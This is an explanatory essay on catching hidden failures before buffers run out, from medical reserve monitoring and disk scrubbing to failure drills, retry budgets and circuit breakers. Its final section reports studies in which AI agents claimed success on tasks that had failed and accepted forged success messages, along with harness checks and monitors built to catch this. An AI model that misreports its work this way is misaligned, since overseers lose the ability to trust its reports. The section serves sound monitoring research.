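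Trends are also safer than single readings. In *Real-Time Comparison of Machine Learning-Enabled Devices for Measuring Compensatory Reserve Status*, Bedolla, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had 20 volunteers wear devices with both algorithms. The trend rule gave 20.5 minutes of warning with one and 17.9 with the other. But simultaneous readings could differ by about 20 percentage points, enough to change a patient's apparent condition.

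Suction is only a substitute for bleeding, and *Verification and Validation of Lower Body Negative Pressure* (Convertino, Snider and colleagues, 2023) compares the two in 12 sedated baboons. The animals lost up to 25% of their blood and went through the suction test four weeks later. The measured responses were statistically indistinguishable. However, the researchers had set the suction to reproduce each animal's earlier pressure in the veins near the heart, and a sample of 12 could miss moderate differences.

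Stewart, Mulligan and colleagues (2014), in *Detection of low-volume blood loss*, tested the index on 244 blood donors, who gave an average of 459 millilitres in about nine minutes. The index fell from 0.78 to 0.63. Systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure during each heartbeat, went from 141 to 138, a difference that could be due to chance.

Stewart and colleagues also compared false alarms, using recordings from 122 of the donors before they gave blood. A drop of 0.05 in the index detected 84% of the donations and gave a false alarm in 14% of the recordings without blood loss. A drop of 8 millimetres in systolic pressure detected 90% but gave a false alarm in 42%. The researchers chose both thresholds from the same data they used to calculate these rates, so the rates are probably somewhat optimistic. Three of the five authors were affiliated with Flashback Technologies.

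#### Injured patients

Results from injured patients are mixed. Gabbay and colleagues review two studies that compare the index with systolic pressure using the area under the curve, which is the chance that a measure ranks a random patient with the condition as worse off than a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Johnson and colleagues studied 89 patients at a trauma centre, some of whom needed life-saving treatment for bleeding. The index scored 0.83 and systolic pressure 0.62. Latimer and colleagues studied 696 injured patients on their way to hospital and found that systolic pressure did better, scoring 0.74 to the index's 0.65.

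Several things could explain the weaker result. Movement in an ambulance can disturb the finger signal, and some patients may already have exhausted their reserve, in which case blood pressure would show it too. Latimer and colleagues also counted patients as in shock if they received blood products, a decision doctors base partly on blood pressure, so the comparison may have favoured blood pressure. But Johnson and colleagues also judged the index by the treatment patients received, so defining shock by treatment cannot fully explain the weaker result.

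Gabbay and colleagues found no study showing that treatment guided by either algorithm improves patients' outcomes. They are also cautious about a competing index that Gabbay invented. The experiments support monitoring reserve to gain time when a situation steadily worsens. Whether doctors can use that time depends on how reliable the signal is in ordinary emergencies, where many patients are not bleeding.

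### False alarms and ignored warnings

Each additional quantity a team monitors can add false alarms, and people who get too many tend to ignore the real ones. Suppose a service takes one sample a minute and sets each alarm to go off falsely once in 10,000 samples, or about once a week. With 20 such alarms whose errors are independent, the team gets a false alarm about every eight hours.

The team can restore the original false-alarm rate by making each alarm 20 times less likely to go off falsely. This adds ln 20, or 3.0, to the numerator of the CUSUM formula. For a shift of one standard deviation, the delay rises from about 18 samples to 24, which is still far below the 460 samples the formula gives for the masked output. More early measurements can therefore be worthwhile even with stricter thresholds, if the team has a good model of normal variation.

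Stricter thresholds do not help when a change is real but needs no action. First attempts may fail more often for ten minutes and then return to normal, or a pump may work harder because the factory is busy. In an extreme example from Google, an alert goes off whenever the error rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1%. It could go off 144 times a day, and the service would still meet its monthly target even if engineers ignored every alert.

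The main remedy is to match the response to the time remaining. A slow loss of reserve can open a ticket without waking anyone. Google Cloud's *alerting on budget burn rate* recommends a longer measuring period for such slow losses, to smooth out short-term variation. SoundCloud's *Alerting on SLOs like Pros* explains that the music service adopted budget alerts partly to avoid flooding its engineers with pages. These recommendations come from engineers' experience, not from controlled comparisons of how people respond to different alerts.

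People can ignore tickets as easily as alarms. The Sriwijaya aircraft's maintenance log contained 65 entries about the autothrottle, yet the fault remained. A ticket therefore needs an owner and an up-to-date forecast of the time left. For the cooling tank, a leak of 10 litres an hour would open a ticket with 120 hours left. The repair takes 48 hours, so if nobody has started it when the forecast drops to 60 hours, the system should page the fitter while there are still 12 hours to spare.

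## Testing without the buffer and limiting what it may absorb

Some hidden faults don't use up any reserve that a monitor could track. An emergency generator with a broken starter looks the same as a working one until the power fails, and a damaged file looks intact until somebody opens it. To find such a fault early, someone has to deliberately use the affected part. Other faults do harm only when the buffer that absorbs them is gone. Engineers look for these by temporarily removing the buffer, or they limit in advance how much it may absorb.

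### How often to inspect a spare

Suppose an archive keeps two copies of its data on separate disks. Each copy fails silently at rate λ. Every T years, the staff check both copies and restore a bad copy from the good one. They lose data only if both copies fail between the same two inspections.

If λT is small, a copy fails in a given interval with a probability of about λT, so both fail with a probability of about (λT)². There are 1/T intervals in a year, so the archive loses data at a rate of about

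(λT)²/T = λ²T.

Calculating from the detection delay gives the same result. The two copies together fail 2λ times a year, each failure stays hidden for T/2 on average, and the other copy fails in that time with probability λT/2. Multiplying 2λ by λT/2 gives λ²T.

With λ = 0.1 a year:

| Arrangement | Data losses a year | Average time until data are lost |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.1 | 10 years |
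| Two copies, never inspected | – | 15 years |
| Two copies, inspected yearly | 0.01 | about 100 years |
| Two copies, inspected weekly | 0.0002 | about 5,200 years |

A second copy that nobody inspects adds only five years. Nearly all of its value comes from the inspections.

The formula applies only when repairs are instant and the copies fail independently. If a repair takes a time R, the rate becomes λ²(T + 2R), so a repair time of one week triples the losses under weekly inspection. If one failure in a hundred destroys both copies at once, for example through a fire or an administrator's mistake, the archive loses data at least 0.001 times a year however often the staff inspect it. That minimum is five times the rate the formula gives for weekly inspection, so separating the copies would then help more than daily inspection.

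A common disk fault of this kind is the latent sector error, in which a small block of data becomes unreadable but goes unnoticed until a program needs it. Storage systems look for these errors by *scrubbing*, or checking every block in turn in the background. *An Analysis of Latent Sector Errors in Disk Drives* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2007) examined 1.53 million drives in use and found such errors on 3.45% of them. Scrubbing, typically done every two weeks, found more than 60% of the errors before any application ran into them. That share would be higher in a rarely used archive, because applications would read few of the damaged blocks.

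The errors also occurred close together on the disk and in time, so finding one during a scrub is a good reason to check the rest of that disk immediately.

A block can also be readable but hold the wrong data. Over 41 months, a similar number of drives had more than 400,000 recorded cases of corruption that the drives had not detected. To find these, the scrub has to compare each block with a checksum (a short code calculated from the original data) or with the other copy.

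Scrubbing takes power and time, especially in an archive that keeps most of its disks switched off. Schwarz, Xin and colleagues (2004) found in *Disk Scrubbing in Large Archival Storage Systems* that checking disks only when they were already on for another reason worked very well.

Similarly, the chance that any standby is broken when someone needs it is about λT/2. A generator that breaks once in five years fails to start in about 10% of power cuts if its owner tests it yearly, and in less than 1% if the owner tests it monthly. An online service's standbys include its backups, older software versions and capacity in other regions, and Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from failures* recommends testing all three regularly.

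### Failure drills at Google and Facebook

A company with several data centres can lose one and keep serving its users, but only if every service can move to another. Google tests this in DiRT, an annual exercise that lasts several days. The organisers shut down data centres and offices, and forbid key experts and managers to take part.

*Weathering the Unexpected*, an account of the programme, describes a simulated earthquake near Google's headquarters. The organisers took down a data centre that held internal systems. Some teams moved their services to their own workstations, but the organisers had also cut off the headquarters campus, so these workarounds failed. The outage also broke the login systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the alerts, but redirecting them required a system that was down. A system for approvals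 moved successfully, but it was useless because everyone who could approve anything was at headquarters.

The exercise also tested the emergency communications plan and exposed faults that server monitoring could not have revealed. In the first drill, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the conference line could hold only 40.

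Each DiRT test needs a plan for undoing it, and a command centre watches all the tests and can reverse any of them. Services known not to survive a test are exempt but count as having failed. Even so, the drills have caused accidental outages and some loss of revenue, and they occupy hundreds of staff for several days.

Google also does this to individual services. If Chubby, an internal service that many others depend on, has been more reliable than promised, engineers take it down on purpose. This exposes any service that has come to rely on Chubby never failing.

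If drills are yearly, a new fault can go undetected for up to a year. Facebook therefore ran "drain tests" several times a week, as Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues describe in *Maelstrom* (2018). In each test, software moved all traffic out of one data centre in steps, as if the data centre were failing, and slowed down if health measurements elsewhere got worse. If a service was in an unexpected state, the drain halted until an operator intervened, which happened once in several dozen tests. A stricter quarterly test isolated the data centre completely.

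Facebook's first drain tests took more than ten hours and were interrupted many times as unknown dependencies came to light. Later, Facebook could move all user-facing traffic out of a data centre in under 40 minutes. In one test, web traffic returned after 55 minutes while a backend service it needed was still switched off. Errors rose in proportion to the traffic and continued until an operator restored the backend at minute 375. The test revealed an unrecorded dependency but caused more than five hours of errors. Even so, Veeraraghavan and colleagues found drain tests a better guide to dependencies than the analysis of logs and traces.

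### Emptying a cache on purpose

Google's chapter *Addressing Cascading Failures* distinguishes a latency cache, which only makes a service faster, from a capacity cache, which the service needs to handle its normal load.

Engineers can find out which kind a service has by making the cache look empty. AWS's *Design considerations* suggests doing this by having the software add a prefix to every lookup key. When an engineer changes the prefix, lookups no longer find the old entries. Changing it back ends the test, as long as the old entries have not expired.

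Doing this to all traffic could cause the overload that the engineers fear, so it is safer to start by sending a small share of requests past the cache. In the earlier example of a service with 2,000 requests a second, the cache answers 90%, so the database receives 200 a second. It can handle 300. If 1% of requests bypass the cache, the database receives 218. At 5% it receives 290, and at 5.6% it reaches its limit. An engineer who raises the share slowly and stops when the database slows down learns that the service could not survive an empty cache, and few users notice anything. The clearest evidence of such faults comes from unplanned tests, such as the cache restarts that caused repeated outages in Twitter's early years.

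### Injecting faults at Netflix

According to InfoQ (2025), Netflix created Chaos Monkey in 2010, a program that randomly shuts down parts of the company's cloud system. In 2014, Netflix added a tool for targeting faults more precisely. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains how the company turned this practice into controlled experiments.

In their example, the service under test records where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, people should still be able to watch videos, though they would lose their place. The software picks 1% of users at random and makes every call to this service fail for them. It compares them with another random 1%, mainly by counting how many videos start successfully.

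Netflix's usual measurements were about five minutes old, so the team built a separate feed that reports every second. The software ends an experiment early if the affected users do much worse than the others. Experiments run only on weekdays from 9 to 5, when engineers are at work, and together they may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region.

The experiments revealed several wrongly set timeouts and services that were more critical to the business than their owners had intended. One experiment delayed calls to a service by about 900 milliseconds. The calling program had a fixed pool of threads, each handling one call at a time. With the default of ten threads, a program can complete only about 11 such calls a second. The program rejected the excess calls and served a fallback, so a slow service had much the same effect as a failed one. The remedy was a shorter timeout.

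A passed test covers only the fault the engineers injected. One experiment at Netflix showed that the system coped well when a service returned errors. But Netflix then had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them, and the fault-injection tool could not simulate this.

Faults that affect few users are also hard to detect. If one brand of television accounts for 0.1% of viewing and cannot play anything during the test, the number of successful starts falls by 0.1%. Distinguishing that drop from chance with reasonable confidence would take about 18 million video starts in each group.

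The automatic experiments also skip any dependency that looks unsafe to fail, for example because it has no fallback. This protects users, but the tests therefore mostly check protections that already exist. The team found inconsistent timeouts without running an experiment, by putting all the settings on one page and reading them.

### Lowering stock at Toyota

Toyota did something similar with factory stock long before online services existed. In its system, each container of parts between two stations carries a card, and a station may fill a container only if it has a card to attach. The number of cards therefore limits the stock. When production runs smoothly, managers remove a few cards and watch which station runs short. They can end the test by putting the cards back.

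Suppose the stock after a machine can supply the next station for 60 minutes, and the machine occasionally jams for 45. The next station never has to wait, so the jams seem unimportant. If managers cut the stock to 40 minutes, the next jam stops that station for five minutes, and someone has to find out why the machine jams.

A record of the lowest stock level would have revealed the 45-minute jam without stopping anyone's work. The argument for actually lowering the stock is that people can ignore a record or a ticket, but they have to deal with a stopped station. Keeping the stock may still be worth its cost if the cause of the jam is very expensive to remove. It is also hard to tell how much of Toyota's success comes from exposing faults this way, because the company changed much else about its factories.

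### A retry budget in numbers

When a test ends, the buffer goes back to absorbing whatever it can. A permanent limit on what the buffer may absorb makes a fault visible once the fault exceeds a size the engineers chose in advance.

Google's *Handling Overload* describes two limits on retries. A request gets at most three attempts, and a client may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. If almost every attempt fails, the load can nearly triple under the first limit alone, while the second holds it to about 1.1 times the normal level.

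The service from the earlier example can handle 1,000 attempts a second, receives 800 requests a second and makes up to four attempts for each. A 10% budget allows 80 retries a second. If a fraction p of attempts fails at random, 800p first attempts fail each second. Once the budget is fully used, 80(1 − p) of those requests succeed on retry.

| Attempts that fail | Attempts per second, no budget | User errors, no budget | Attempts per second, with budget | User errors, with budget |
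|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 842 | 0.0006% | 842 | 0.0006% |
| 10% | 889 | 0.01% | 880 | 1% |
| 20% | 998 | 0.16% | 880 | 12% |
| 100% | 3,200 | 100% | 880 | 100% |

The retry budget has no effect until about 9% of attempts fail. Beyond that, users begin to see errors, and an alarm set at a 1% user error rate sounds when 10% of attempts fail. Without the budget, the same alarm sounds at about 21%, because retries overload the service once slightly more than 20% of attempts fail. If the failure rate rises by one percentage point a day, the alarm sounds about 11 days sooner with the budget.

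When 20% of attempts fail, the budget raises the error rate from one request in 600, a level at which the service is just about coping, to one in eight. If the failures are harmless and about to stop, the extra errors bring no benefit.

In return, the service can recover from a short outage, because the load never exceeds 880 attempts a second. By the rule given earlier, the normal load at which recovery is certain rises from 250 requests a second to about 909. Without a budget, the operator would have to leave three-quarters of the capacity idle to get the same certainty. In *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko (2024) argues more generally that keeping a system out of the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible and sometimes very expensive, and so recommends making triggers less harmful and protecting the weakest components.

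Retry budgets matter even more where programs call each other in layers. In Google's example, three layers each make up to four attempts, so one user click can cause 64 attempts on the database. With a 10% retry budget in each layer, the average would be at most 1.33 attempts per click. A server can also return an error that means "overloaded; don't retry", which the layers above pass on without retrying.

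### Circuit breakers and expiry times

A *circuit breaker* is software that stops calling a service after too many recent calls have failed. Callers then immediately get an error or a fallback instead of waiting for a timeout. Without a breaker, if a dead service receives 100 calls a second and each takes two seconds to time out, 200 calls are waiting at any moment. After a pause, the breaker lets a trial call through to see whether the service has recovered.

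A breaker that opens on too little evidence turns glitches into outages. Suppose 10% of calls fail at random. If the breaker opens when at least half of the last four calls have failed, any given four calls have about a 5% chance of opening it. If the breaker uses the last 20 calls instead, the chance is about 1 in 140,000.

The opening of a circuit breaker is a clear, timestamped sign of a fault, but the system has to report it to someone. If the breaker opens silently and the program serves a fallback, the fault becomes harder to find than before, because the program stops making the calls that were failing and the error graph improves.

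Google uses a gentler version in which each client compares the number of requests it attempted in the past two minutes with the number the server accepted. When attempts exceed twice the number accepted, the client starts to reject some of its own requests. A ratio of 1.1 would waste fewer server resources, but Google generally prefers 2 because the extra requests let clients detect sooner that the server has recovered.

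Fallback data need an age limit. Suppose a shop converts its prices with exchange rates from an outside feed, and uses the last known rates if the feed fails. It could sell at old rates for months unless they expire. If they expire after 24 hours, the shop then returns to its home currency, so the fault stays hidden for a day at most, even if every alarm fails. The limit should be longer than a normal interruption plus repair time, but shorter than the time in which old rates could cause a serious loss. An alarm after one hour gives the staff 23 hours to restore the feed before customers notice.

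The age of the rates has to count from when the feed supplied them. If three programs pass the rates along and each keeps its copy for 24 hours after receiving it, the last one may be using rates that are three days old.

Some fallbacks never look out of date. When Netflix cannot produce personal recommendations, it can show generally popular titles, which would look fine to most viewers for years. Such fallbacks need a limit on how long or how often the program uses them.

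### Stopping at the first defect

The strictest limit is to absorb nothing. If a machine on a production line makes a defective part, the line stops until someone has dealt with the cause. Whether stopping is worthwhile depends on how likely the fault is to persist. Suppose a five-minute stop reduces output by eight parts, and a persistent fault would spoil 100 parts before an inspector found it. If losing a part's production is as bad as spoiling a part, stopping is worthwhile when the fault has more than an 8% chance of persisting.

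Stopping the line only after two defects in a row can be a good compromise. If 1% of parts are defective by chance and the line makes 100 an hour, stopping at every defect causes about one unnecessary stop an hour. Two in a row occur by chance about once in 100 hours. If a persistent fault spoils every part, waiting for the second defect produces only one more bad part.

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord that calls the team leader at once, but the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station. If they solve the problem by then, the line does not stop. The buffer is the time left in the station, and the leader knows about the problem from the start of that time.

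### When to keep serving and when to stop

A test can cause the kind of outage it is meant to prevent, as Google and Facebook both found. The risk is often still worth taking because the engineers choose the time, are at their desks and know what they have just changed, none of which is true if the same fault appears on its own at night. But they need a way to recover if the protections fail, so Google advises keeping extra capacity ready for any test on real traffic. A team without spare capacity should start with a separate copy of the system, even though a copy may not behave exactly like the original. The companies' accounts show that tests find faults that other methods missed, but they don't compare similar services with and without tests, so it is unclear how many outages the tests prevent.

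Availability should come first if stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for an aircraft in flight or a hospital ventilator. It should also come first if the output is still correct and the fault will probably pass, which is why retrying a lost connection makes sense. Early visibility should come first if the output may be wrong, because every hour of normal-looking service then adds to the damage. A payment system that can no longer check balances should therefore stop making payments, but a shop should keep selling if only its product recommendations fail. A persistent fault that nobody has reported is also a reason to let some errors through, especially if a stop would be short and do little harm.

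A system can often keep serving users while it reports its condition to the people who can repair it. A search service can respond to heavy load by searching only part of its data, and a server can reject less important requests first. Google recommends an alert when too many servers enter such a degraded mode. It also recommends regularly running a few servers close to overload to exercise this mode, because code that rarely runs often does not work.

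Users need to know only what affects their decisions. If a shop's stock database fails, the shop can show the last known figures with the time they were recorded, and stop taking orders for items that were nearly sold out. Staff should get an alert as soon as the shop switches to the old figures, with the time left until they expire. Every program that passes on the figures has to include the time they were recorded, because otherwise the next program will treat old figures as current.

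## Monitoring AI agents for hidden failures

For a company whose AI agents run thousands of tasks, the cheapest thing to monitor is the final report, which most users also rely on. But the model that writes the report may have overlooked the fault.

### The agent's own report

In September 2026, a developer described 160 runs of a browser agent, which operates web pages on a user's behalf. Two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, each attempted four small tasks 20 times. The tasks included logging in and deleting items until one was left. After every run, separate software checked the page against a success condition that the developer had set beforehand and hidden from the agent. The agents succeeded in 64 runs, and five runs reached the step limit without a conclusion. In the other 91, the agents reported success although the task had failed, and they did not report a failure in any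 run.

The developer also tried a loud fault, which ended the agent's session halfway through the task. Mistral Small reported this fault in 18 of 20 runs.

One person wrote the tasks, the software and the analysis, and the results differed greatly between tasks. Both models always managed to log in, but gpt-oss-120b failed a counting task every time. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence about other agents. In these runs, though, a report of success did not help distinguish successful runs from failed ones, because every undisturbed run that reached a conclusion reported success.

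Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied much larger collections of runs. In one of them, tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. The agents, based on eight models, failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Advani used the wording of the agent's last message to identify claims of success, which appeared in 45% to 48% of the failed airline and retail runs but only 3% of the failed telecom runs. The simulated telecom customer could check the result independently, which may explain the difference, but telecom was the only set of tasks that allowed this.

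These figures give a rough estimate of how much a claim of success lowers the chance that a run failed. That chance is 17.5% before reading the agent's report. If every successful run ends with a claim of success, the chance is still 7% to 11% after reading one. The range depends on how one counts the fifth of failures whose wording was ambiguous. A hand check of 200 messages agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases.

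In the second collection, AppWorld, the agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so the results do not depend on wording. They recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. These agents used older models such as GPT-4o, and Advani left out two agent designs that always recorded success.

False reports are also common in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real programming sessions, though one such claim does not mean that the whole job failed. In a separate set of claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work. Dealing with a case took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of agent time.

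Self-checking does not help an agent that checks against the wrong standard. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines all 45 failures of one agent on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks. The agent ended 35 of them with a final report, each time stating that it had verified every requirement.

Some agents do not check the result once a tool reports success. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop, received a forged success message and finished without checking the order status. Four of the six text-based agents in that study declared the task complete in at least 99% of the runs with interference, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed.

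### Checks by the surrounding software

The software that runs an agent's tool calls, often called the harness, can check each reply before passing it to the model. Dip and colleagues, whose faulty catalogue misled the GPT-5.6 models, built such a harness, called SilentGuard.

The researchers first looked for silent faults in real services by sending deliberately flawed requests to 15 public interfaces, mostly research databases. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered search, with no error. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct count. The researchers could test 14 of the services for missing records, and six of those returned fewer records than requested without an error. Three services ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. Of the 15 services, 11 had at least one silent fault. The survey does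 not show how often agents send such requests.

SilentGuard's count check compares a total with the sum of its two parts. Suppose a catalogue has 120 tumour samples and the agent queries how many passed quality control. The harness also queries how many did not pass, and the two counts must add up to 120. If the catalogue ignores the quality condition, it returns 120 both times, and the sum is 240.

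A value-swap check changes the value in a filter, for example from one species to another. If the result count stays the same, the service has probably ignored the filter. The swap caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names. A parameter check compares every filter name with the service's published list and stops the request if a name is missing.

#### Warning, permission and withholding

Dip and colleagues then compared several responses to a suspect count, using agents based on seven open models.

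| Response to a suspect count | Wrong answers, faulty catalogue | Correct answers, working catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| A judge model reviews the reply and advises the agent | 71.7% | 80.7% |
| The harness warns the agent that the count check failed | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| The same warning, and the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| A judge model that sees the check's results can block the count | 6.1% | 81.7% |
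| The harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warning alone changed little, although the agents noticed it. In tests with an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. They still gave the number, apparently because they thought the task required one.

Allowing models to answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers, but their share still ranged from zero to 59% across models. Allowing that answer without providing the check's evidence had almost no effect, and 73.3% of answers were wrong.

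When the harness decides how to handle a failed check, it first repeats the request once. If the new reply also fails, the harness removes the count from the reply and tells the agent why. It then accepts only a count that has passed the check. After rejecting two counts that have not passed, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

Removing the number matters because, when the harness left it visible but refused to accept it, the open models gave wrong answers in 8.8% of runs and the three GPT-5.6 models in 33.9%. The open models, at least, often kept trying other queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count, even though it answered a different question.

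The false alarm rate depended on the kind of check. The judge model flagged 13.9% of runs with a working catalogue, even though it was given the results of the count check. Rules learned from earlier good replies flagged 6.2% of runs with a working catalogue and only 3.5% of runs with a faulty one, so they were useless for detecting this fault. In a replay of queries to real services, the count check raised no false alarms on 49 correct answers, though with a sample that small the true rate could still be as high as 6%. The count check can also give wrong results if records have missing values or if the total changes between queries.

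Withholding answers can prevent errors, but it rarely leads to correct answers. When the catalogue was faulty, withholding reduced correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the rest became "cannot be determined". In a test of the harness without a model on six new kinds of fault, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%. Errors remained because some faulty replies were consistent with each other. A version that tried to automatically repair counts gave more correct answers on these faults but also marked 49 wrong repairs as verified.

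A simpler check of parameters was enough for one common mistake, using a wrong filter name. When agents used nine real services whose documentation gave a slightly wrong filter name, the full system cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%, and the parameter check alone cut them to 21.0%. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to about 70%, since an agent that learns a filter name is invalid can often find the right one.

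A withheld count is more useful than a wrong one to whoever has to repair the service, because it signals a failure that a wrong count would hide. The harness can send the failed check straight to the service's owner, who can then learn of the failure from the first affected task.

### Comparing many runs

An agent may gradually take longer or leave more fields empty, which a check on a single reply cannot reveal. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) propose a method that looks for such changes across runs. It measures quality (whether the result is correct), suitability (whether the agent followed its instructions and the proper process) and efficiency (how much time, computing and human review the task took).

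Some of the method's monitors compare documents within one run, and others compare a run with all the other runs. If the other runs extracted 90% of fields on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a run that extracted 84% is three standard deviations below average, which exceeds the usual limit of two. The calculation leaves out the run being tested, because an extreme run would shift the average towards itself and look less unusual. A separate structural monitor checks whether the parts of the system fit together, for example whether every listed document reached the later steps.

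The method also uses variation between runs as a clue to the cause. It divides the standard deviation of findings per run by the mean. A ratio near zero suggests a fixed defect that affects every run the same way, while a high ratio suggests a problem that depends on the documents or on chance.

Boston and colleagues tried this on a system that searches accounts for unrecorded debts. They used invoices, orders, bank statements and other documents from 120 fictional companies. For 100 companies, the system processed an error-free version of the documents and a version with a single planted error. For the other 20, it processed only an error-free version, for a total of 220 runs. The system had two known defects: it read every document as an invoice, and it gave the step that compares documents nothing to compare.

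| Monitors | Findings per run | Variation (standard deviation / mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted fields match the document | 45.7 | 0.02 |
| Completeness and timing of processing | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| All listed documents processed | 1.0 | 0 |

The monitors found no difference between runs with planted errors and runs without them. The system's own defects produced the same findings in both. Boston and colleagues take this as a reason to repair such defects before trying to detect individual mistakes.

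They also ranked the findings on four severity levels adapted from a US military safety standard. A catastrophic finding stops automatic processing, a critical one goes to a person, a marginal one is only sampled periodically, and a negligible one needs no human attention. This reduced 10,453 findings to 243 for people to investigate. However, 220 of those came from hidden files that the simulator had wrongly counted as documents, so only 23 concerned the system itself.

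A more serious flaw was that the ranking judged each finding separately. More than 10,000 findings came from a single defect, which made the system treat every document as an invoice and helped hide every planted error. Because each finding was marginal by itself, the rules sent them all to automatic tracking, where nobody would review them. A better rule would combine identical findings from every run into a single ticket and rank that ticket by its total effect.

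Comparing runs with each other does not reveal a fault that affects every run equally, because no run stands out. A team therefore also needs a fixed standard, such as the results from a period when people checked the work by hand.

### How much monitoring a task needs

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for detecting failures while an agent is still acting, because agents change things directly and a mistake can do harm before anyone reads the result. It describes automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour, flags anomalies, and then stops the agent or calls in a person.

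The report names three grounds for deciding how much monitoring a use needs:

- *Stakes* are high if the agent handles sensitive data, affects someone's health or can alter critical systems. They are low if it schedules meetings or summarises text.
- *Reversibility* is low for payments, deleted records and sent messages, and high for work in a test environment.
- *Affordances* are what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in less predictable ways than one with a fixed sequence of steps.

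A rough calculation can set a budget for monitoring. Suppose an undetected mistake costs $400 and happens once in 200 tasks. A monitor that catches 80% of mistakes in time saves an average of $1.60 per task, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. If an agent that summarises meetings makes mistakes at the same rate, but each costs only $2, the same monitor would save less than a cent per task.

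When to check an agent's action depends mainly on whether the action can be reversed. An agent can correct a draft later, but a payment has to be checked before the money is sent.

### A design for an invoice agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to process 1,000 supplier invoices a week. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the supplier, matches the purchase order and enters a payment. The harness should log the agent's actions, because the agent might leave its own workarounds out of a log it kept itself.

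| Step | Attempts and errors | Substitutes | Unverified values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Repeated scans, unreadable pages | Amount taken from the covering email | Fields the agent filled in but did not find on the invoice |
| Look up the supplier | Failed searches | Details from an old copy of the supplier register | Bank account that no register supplied |
| Match the order | Failed searches, error messages | Order found in a PDF, not in the order system | Quantities the agent did not compare |
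| Enter the payment | Repeated requests, missing confirmations | Payment entered through another form | Payment reference that no system returned |

The harness can treat any source outside an approved list as a substitute, which also covers unforeseen workarounds. A company may have to add much of this logging itself. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a later report from Partnership on AI, found that current agent frameworks do not consistently produce the records needed for monitoring.

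The company can calculate two rates from the log. The completion rate is the share of invoices that end with a payment entered. The clean completion rate counts only those that the agent completed with no substitute, no unverified value and at most one retry per step.

The following numbers are invented. In week 3, the purchasing department introduces a new format for order numbers, which the order system's search function rejects. The agent finds the new orders in a folder of PDFs instead. Each week, more invoices refer to new orders, so the agent needs the folder more often. In week 9, someone closes the folder during a clean-up.

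| Week | Completion rate | Clean completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 94% |
| 2 | 97% | 94% |
| 3 | 97% | 91% |
| 4 | 97% | 86% |
| 5 | 96% | 80% |
| 6 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 97% | 65% |
| 8 | 96% | 57% |
| 9 | 53% | 50% |

An alarm set at a 95% completion rate goes off in week 9, when almost half the invoices are stuck, while one set at a 90% clean completion rate goes off in week 4. With 1,000 invoices a week, the clean rate usually varies by chance by no more than 1.5 percentage points, so a cumulative alarm rule could respond to the drop in week 3. The log also helps locate the problem, since nearly all the new workarounds occur at the order-matching step, after the same error message.

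The clean rate can also fall for harmless reasons, for example if many new suppliers send poor scans. And it can stay high during a fault that produces no error. For example, if the order system returns only half the lines of an order, the log contains no failed attempt and no substitute. The harness therefore also needs consistency checks, such as checking that the order lines add up to the order total.

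### Checking that the payment exists

Even a log with no errors records only what the agent and its tools did. A separate program with read-only access can check the accounting system for the intended payment. It should find exactly one payment for the invoice, for the right amount and to the account in the supplier register, by a set deadline. The company has to write this condition before the agent starts, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's answer.

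In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) tested this kind of check on a real data storage service with several sites. Agents based on seven models had to copy a file to another site or delete one from every site. Changes take time to spread through the service, so a request can succeed before the file has moved. A program checked the storage every three seconds for 30 seconds, and a run counted as successful if the file reached the required state in that time. The researchers then worked out how simpler monitors would have classified the same runs.

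| Evidence used by the monitor | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Error messages and service health | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A model's reading of the agent's transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the storage when the agent reported | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The model that read the transcripts accepted no failures, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. Checking the storage once worked well for copies but badly for deletions, which shows that the timing of a check matters. Repeated checking has no errors in this comparison because the researchers used it to define success.

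The agents had usually looked at the evidence before they made a false report. In 20 of the 21 false reports about copying, the agent had read something back from the service. Some agents ignored an empty result, and others mistook the start of the transfer for its completion. A few of the files arrived after the deadline.

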